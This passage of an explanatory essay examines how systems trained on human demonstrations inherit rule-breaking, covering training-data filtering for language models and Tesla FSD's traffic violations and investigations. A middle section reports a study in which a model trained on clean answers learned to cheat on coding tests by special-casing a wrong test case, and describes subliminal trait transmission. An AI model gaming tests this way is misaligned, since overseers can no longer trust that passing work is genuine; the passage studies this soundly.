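This is a good result for weighting, though ten attempts can't rule out a violation rate of one in four. Clean demonstrations also don't guarantee clean behavior, since a robot trained only on cautious driving still went too close to the obstacles. Small copying errors can lead a system into situations the demonstrator never faced, and such errors are more harmful when the demonstrator leaves little room. The study doesn't report how much room the robots left when they were outside the unsafe distance, which would have been the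 most direct measure of how close they came to the line.

### Deleting, tagging, rewriting and adding text

Language model developers have cleaned training data on a much larger scale. For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), researchers removed the most toxic documents from the Pile, a large text collection, and trained a model on the rest. Higher scores in the two middle columns mean more toxic output.

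| Text kept | Toxic output after toxic prompts | Toxic output after other prompts | Loss of ability to recognize toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88.9 | 44.4 | – |
| 99.1% | 85.6 | 43.9 | 0.5% |
| 97.4% | 80.4 | 41.9 | 0.9% |
| 90.8% | 83.3 | 39.9 | 1.0% |

Deleting 9% of the text lowered toxic output by about 10% after ordinary prompts but only 6% after toxic ones. A toxic prompt works a little like later selection, because it steers the model towards behavior in which violations are common. The strictest of these filters did slightly worse than a milder one after toxic prompts. The model also became a little worse at recognizing toxic text, which would matter if developers wanted to use it as a filter.

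Developers can tag bad text instead of deleting it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of using human preferences during training, on three tasks. Conditional training gave the best trade-off. In this method, the model learns from all the text together with scores for how acceptable each part is, and users can then ask for text with a good score. This satisfied the preferences much better than ordinary training followed by correction, and the model kept its performance on other tasks.

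If the model learns perfectly, training it on tagged text and then conditioning on the good tag gives a quantilizer the same base distribution as filtering out all text without that tag. The advantage of tagging in practice is that the model still learns from the text a filter would remove, including what bad text looks like.

According to *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), models trained on more toxic text produced more of it at first, but developers could then reduce their toxicity more easily because the models had formed a more distinct internal representation of it. If the data contains too much toxic text, toxicity can become harder to steer again. A developer who judges a filter by the raw model's violation rate could therefore choose the wrong data for the finished system. However, the later step in that study was designed to reduce toxicity, whereas a quantilizer selects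 for a score that may reward violations.

Rewriting is another alternative to deletion. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) includes instructions for turning a harmful text into a conversation between a parent and a middle-school-age child. The parent has to keep the original ideas but rephrase anything harmful and explain why it is sensitive. Every sentence must be safe when read out of context.

Rewriting the data changes what the 1/q guarantee means because, unlike filtering, it adds acts that nobody performed. The guarantee still limits harm relative to the rewritten data, but designers can no longer rely on the record of human behavior to show that the average harm in that data is low. For example, if they edited every speeding driver's record to show the speed limit, the data might include cars taking a sharp bend at the limit when no real driver would.

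Developers can also leave the bad text in and add good examples. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to an existing training mix and reports that this improves the model's tendencies but slightly reduces its general abilities. The method is easy to adopt because it doesn't seem to require filtering the rest of the data.

Diluting a common habit in the training data takes many added records. On American freeways where 70% of vehicles exceed the speed limit, designers would need to add 13 lawful records for each real one to bring the rate down to 5%. A 0.1-quantilizer could then still speed on half of its trips.

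### Clean answers that taught a model to cheat

All of these methods assume that bad behavior comes from bad examples. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption by training a model only on honest answers.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini simple programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by making an exception for the wrong case, which they counted as cheating. They first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to cheat, and it cheated 28% of the time. For each problem they sampled ten answers and chose an honest one where they could, then filtered out any cheating that remained. They also checked the data by hand and removed two or three cheats that the automatic judge had missed, which left 146 honest answers.

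They then trained the model on these answers without the instruction to cheat. On new problems of the same kind, it cheated significantly more often than before the training. When they kept the instruction in the training data, the same answers made the model cheat less, as one would expect.

The honest answers included written reasoning, but the filter had judged only the final programs. Half of the reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. Some considered cheating before settling on an honest solution. With the instruction removed, the model apparently learned to think about the tests without being asked to, and this sometimes led it to cheat on new problems.

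The effect depended on how much the model cheated to begin with. The same data raised cheating in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated a lot. But in every model, leaving out the instruction led to more cheating than keeping it in. Clean examples may therefore still help overall when a habit is already common, even if they contain some of the reasoning behind it.

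The experiment is small and used only one kind of task, and its authors don't think it explains why leading models cheat. It also didn't test the answers without their reasoning. Several readers suggested that test, and most who predicted the result expected the effect to shrink or disappear. If they are right, recordings of acts alone, such as a car's speed and position, are less exposed to the problem than recordings of people thinking aloud.

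Acts recorded without their conditions can still reflect those conditions. Suppose designers record the trips of couriers who are under pressure to be quick, but don't record the pressure, and then delete every trip with a violation. The remaining trips are lawful but hurried, and a system trained on them would learn to hurry by default. In follow-up work, Azarbal reverses the change of prompt, so that the model answers under instructions that discourage misbehavior and is then trained on those answers under more permissive instructions. The equivalent for human data would be to record people where the rules are well enforced and use the recordings to train a system for places where enforcement is weaker.

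Filtered data can also pass on a trait that isn't visible in the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes an experiment that Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told a language model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes declared a love of cats. The data contained no mention of cats, so no filter based on its meaning could catch this.

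The effect generally requires both models to start from the same base model. Azarbal and colleagues found that their data also increased cheating in other base models, compared with ordinary training on the same answers, so they concluded that hidden signals of this kind can't fully explain their results.

Subliminal learning becomes relevant when designers have a language model rewrite human demonstrations or add synthetic ones, and then train a closely related model on the result. It gives no reason to think that filtered recordings of human drivers still pass on a tendency to speed, because people don't share a base model with the systems that learn from them.

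## Cars that learn from human drivers

Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), resembles a quantilizer in that it learns from recordings of human drivers, many of whom break traffic laws, and its users can select for faster progress. But no carmaker is known to use a quantilizer, and nothing public suggests that FSD samples at random or caps the density ratio. The 1/q guarantee therefore doesn't apply to it, and FSD's traffic violations can't be used to test the bound p/q. They can show whether human rule-bending causes trouble for a developer in practice, and how the developer responds.

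### A rolling stop written by hand

Tesla's "rolling stop" feature, its clearest case of deliberate rule-bending, had nothing to do with imitation. Tesla introduced it on October 20, 2020, in a software update for a limited group of early users, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022). Consumer Reports writes that a car with the feature on could pass through a four-way stop at up to 5.6 mph if visibility was clear, every road into the intersection had a speed limit below 30 mph, and the car detected no other cars, pedestrians or bicycles.

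Tesla set these conditions by hand, so the feature isn't evidence about what a system learns from human data. Tesla seems to have been trying to allow a violation only where it would do little hidden harm. The conditions also resemble those in which people are least likely to stop.

Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 and decided on January 20 to disable the feature. The recall covered 53,822 cars. A week later, Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries linked to the feature, which had been available for 15 months. Without a count of the cars' rolling stops, that is weak evidence of safety. But the recall didn't depend on proof of harm, because the defect NHTSA (2022) recorded was that a car might go through an all-way stop without stopping first. In the terms used earlier, Tesla had treated the hidden cost as expected harm, while under the recall every violation was a cost.

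A year later, in February 2023, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with the FSD Beta software. Fortune (2023) reports that the reasons again included failing to stop completely, as well as not always following speed limits. Tesla hadn't yet presented the version of FSD that it described as learning to drive from video, so this recall also provides little evidence about imitation.

### Learning to stop from people who don't

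Later in 2023, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, demonstrated that version, FSD 12, on a drive through Palo Alto. According to InsideEVs, Musk said the system had no line of code for stopping at stop signs, slowing down for speed bumps or leaving room for cyclists. It had instead learned to mimic people from video recorded by Teslas around the world.

If that is accurate, the system learned about stop signs only from human behavior. A system that faithfully imitated the drivers filmed in Connecticut would break the law at about three in four stop signs, even without selection for speed.

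Musk was describing a demonstration, and Tesla may since have added explicit checks to the software or changed the training data. The obvious way to change the data is to search the recordings for full stops and give them more weight. With the Connecticut figures, full stops would make up 95% of the reweighted data if each had about 60 times the weight of any other recording. They would then be four times as common as among real drivers, so the worst-case multiplier for unforeseen harms would rise only fourfold.

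That would be a large improvement for a system that only imitates, but a 0.1-quantilizer that ranked acts by time saved could still roll through half of all stop signs. To lower that to 5%, designers would have to cut violations in the data to 0.5%, which takes a weight of about 630.

Using one weight for all intersections also produces uneven results. Suppose drivers stop completely 15% of the time at quiet intersections and 33% of the time at busy ones. If full stops get 60 times the weight of rolling stops, an imitator still rolls through about 9% of stops at quiet intersections and 3% at busy ones. Developers who checked only the average would miss this difference. They could set a separate weight for each kind of intersection if they had enough recorded full stops at each.

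A check on the car's planned movements could do more than any weight. The software could reject every plan that passes a stop sign without coming to a full stop, however rare full stops are in the data. A system that favored progress would then choose the shortest stops the check allowed, much as the filtered drivers in the earlier speed example gathered just below the limit. Like the robot arms' safety check, this check would not help if the car failed to detect the sign.

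### Choosing how far to exceed the limit

An older edition of *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, in Tesla's owner's manual, describes a setting called Max Speed Offset. It let the owner choose by what percentage the car could exceed the speed limit if needed to match the flow of traffic. In effect, this was a filter with a cutoff that the owner set above the prohibition line.

Version 14 of FSD, released in October 2025, replaced the number with five driving styles. The current edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes them as follows:

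| Profile | Speed | Lane changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Under the speed limit | – |
| Chill | Drives in slower lanes | Minimal |
| Standard | Normal, adjusted to the flow of traffic | – |
| Hurry | Faster | More frequent |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry | More frequent |

The Model 3 edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* describes the Sloth profile slightly differently, as driving "at or below" the speed limit. Larry's World's *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed* reports that, in a test of an early release, only Sloth stayed within the limit. According to release notes reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds, and the speed FSD chooses may differ from the limit.

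Sloth is the default, so a new owner starts with lawful speeds. But FSD keeps the owner's latest choice, such as Hurry, for later trips. The profiles therefore let owners select for progress, although they don't show whether Tesla produces each style by changing the training data, the score or a speed cap.

Standard can lead to speeding even without a preference for fast driving. On American freeways, a car that matched the average speed would always be about 4 mph over the limit, whereas an agent that copied one driver at random would keep to the limit 30% of the time. Copying the average, like strong selection, can turn something most drivers do into something the car always does, but the car would exceed the limit only moderately.

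NHTSA asked Tesla about its Mad Max mode in October 2025, after reports on social media that the mode exceeded speed limits. Carrier Management (2025) quotes the agency as holding the person behind the wheel "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws. Holding the driver responsible doesn't make the system less likely to break those laws, and it assumes that the driver can control the speed. The columnist at Larry's World objected that Tesla had removed a safety feature by taking away the owner's ability to set a maximum speed.

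### Keeping up with traffic

The main argument for letting a car speed is that keeping strictly to the limit can be dangerous, because a car going much slower than the traffic around it forces other drivers to brake or overtake. In July 2026, a Tesla owner argued in Electrek that nobody wants a car to do exactly 50 km/h in a 50 zone while everyone else does 60. The owner also wanted the old speed offset back, because the Standard profile didn't always drive at a comfortable speed.

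A car driving at the speed limit stands out more on some roads than on others. On American freeways, most vehicles would be going faster. On the Phoenix and San Francisco streets that Campolettano and colleagues measured, fewer than half would be, so the car's speed would be near the median. The case for exceeding the limit is much weaker on those streets.

Even on freeways, matching the flow of traffic only slightly reduces the difference between a car's speed and other vehicles' speeds. Under the normal curve fitted earlier to American freeway speeds, a car at the limit differs from another vehicle by 6.7 mph on average. A car at the average traffic speed, 4 mph over the limit, still differs by 5.9 mph because other drivers' speeds vary so much. The benefit could be larger in dense traffic, where everyone moves at nearly the same speed and one slower car holds up a whole lane.

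This argument hardly justifies a quantilizer's speeding. The 0.1-quantilizer that would average 17 mph over the limit on these freeways would differ from other vehicles by about 13 mph on average, twice as much as a car that obeys the limit would. If differences in speed are the danger, designers should favor speeds near the middle of the human distribution, and plain imitation does that better than selection for speed.

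The argument also has to be weighed against the harm speed itself causes. In the crash model that Campolettano and colleagues used, driving at 60 km/h instead of 50 roughly doubles the rate of fatal crashes. That is a lot of added risk for the sake of matching other drivers' speed on a street with pedestrians. The balance could be different on a freeway without pedestrians, where a car can also obstruct traffic less by keeping to a slower lane, as Tesla's Chill profile does.

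Waymo designs its driverless taxis to keep to the speed limit, but they have still committed traffic violations. In late 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo vehicles that failed to slow down or stop fully for school buses, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened a similar one several months later. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) lists this behavior among Waymo's recall issues. Few people would defend passing a stopped school bus as keeping up with traffic, since traffic is legally required to stop so that children can cross.

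### Red lights and wrong lanes

The largest US investigation into traffic violations by FSD began on October 7, 2025. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas. In its opening document, NHTSA (2025) counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. The reports fall mainly into these groups, some of which overlap:

| Alleged behavior | Complaints | Crash-order reports | Media reports |
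|---|---|---|---|
| Running or misreading a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an opposing lane or turning the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

A standing federal order requires manufacturers to file the crash reports. All six reports in the red-light group describe collisions with other vehicles in the intersection, and four of the crashes injured people. Several of the incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since fixed the problem there.

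Most of these acts are far from borderline. Plenty of people drive 5 mph over the limit, but few intend to turn into oncoming traffic. Errors by a learned model therefore explain the reports at least as well as copied habits do. Some of the cars entered the intersection against a red light after stopping completely. American drivers often do this lawfully when they turn right, so a system might learn a lawful act and repeat it in the wrong place. Filtering violations out of the recordings wouldn't prevent that mistake.

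The counts can't show how often FSD breaks the law, because people seldom report mild violations and drivers prevent some others by taking over in time. Calculating a rate would require the distance driven with FSD engaged. NHTSA asked Tesla for this distance by month in a letter dated December 3, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 reports filed under its crash-reporting order and 4 media reports.

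Tesla's answers were due on January 19, 2026, but finding the violations in its records took longer. A keyword search had returned many unrelated items, and on January 12, according to NHTSA (2026), 8,313 records still needed manual review. Tesla could process about 300 a day. In March, NHTSA gave Tesla until April 17 to finish its account of the crashes (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026). Since then, NHTSA does not appear to have closed or upgraded the investigation, or to have obtained a recall through it.

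A separate investigation of FSD has gone further. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that in March 2026 NHTSA moved it to an engineering analysis, the stage that usually precedes a recall, and extended it to about 3.2 million vehicles. But according to NHTSA, that investigation concerns how FSD performs in reduced roadway visibility, so its progress isn't evidence about copied rule-breaking.

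### Tracing a violation to its cause

In Buena Vista, New Jersey, a Tesla Model 3 ran a stop sign and killed an 82-year-old man. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that Tesla's own data confirmed that driver assistance was on. This doesn't establish why the car failed to stop. The system might have learned from people who don't stop, or it might have failed to detect the sign.

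In its December letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for some of the evidence needed to identify what went wrong in each crash. Tesla has to provide a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation and shows how the system classified the signals and signs, whether that was accurate, whether it conflicted with map data, and what the system planned to do. The fault lay in perception if the software classified a red light as green, and in how it chose its acts if it classified the light correctly and still planned to drive on.

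Even then, investigators would need to know what the system had learned from. The letter asks Tesla for causes, failure mechanisms and a description of the design, but none of its eleven questions mentions training data. Tesla's answers may also stay private. In a different NHTSA inquiry, Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) asked the agency to withhold all the information the company had marked in its response.

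A newer case involves driverless cars. In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. On October 9, the agency opened a file covering about 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes, and the petition's evidence consists of three videos. The agency has until about January 21, 2027, to decide whether to investigate (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*).

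If the allegation is true, the robotaxis may be copying people who don't slow down for schools, or Tesla may allow them some margin over every limit. They may also miss the lower limit, since it applies only at certain times. According to a report linked by Claims Journal, a Belgian safety group found that Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits.

Repeated measurements could narrow down the cause without access to Tesla's data. If a robotaxi drives past a school at the same speed whether or not the zone is active, it has probably missed the lower limit. If it slows down when the zone becomes active but stays a few miles per hour above the new limit, it has evidently responded to the change, which makes a copied habit or a deliberate margin more likely. Telling a copied habit from a deliberate margin would still require Tesla's training data or its settings.
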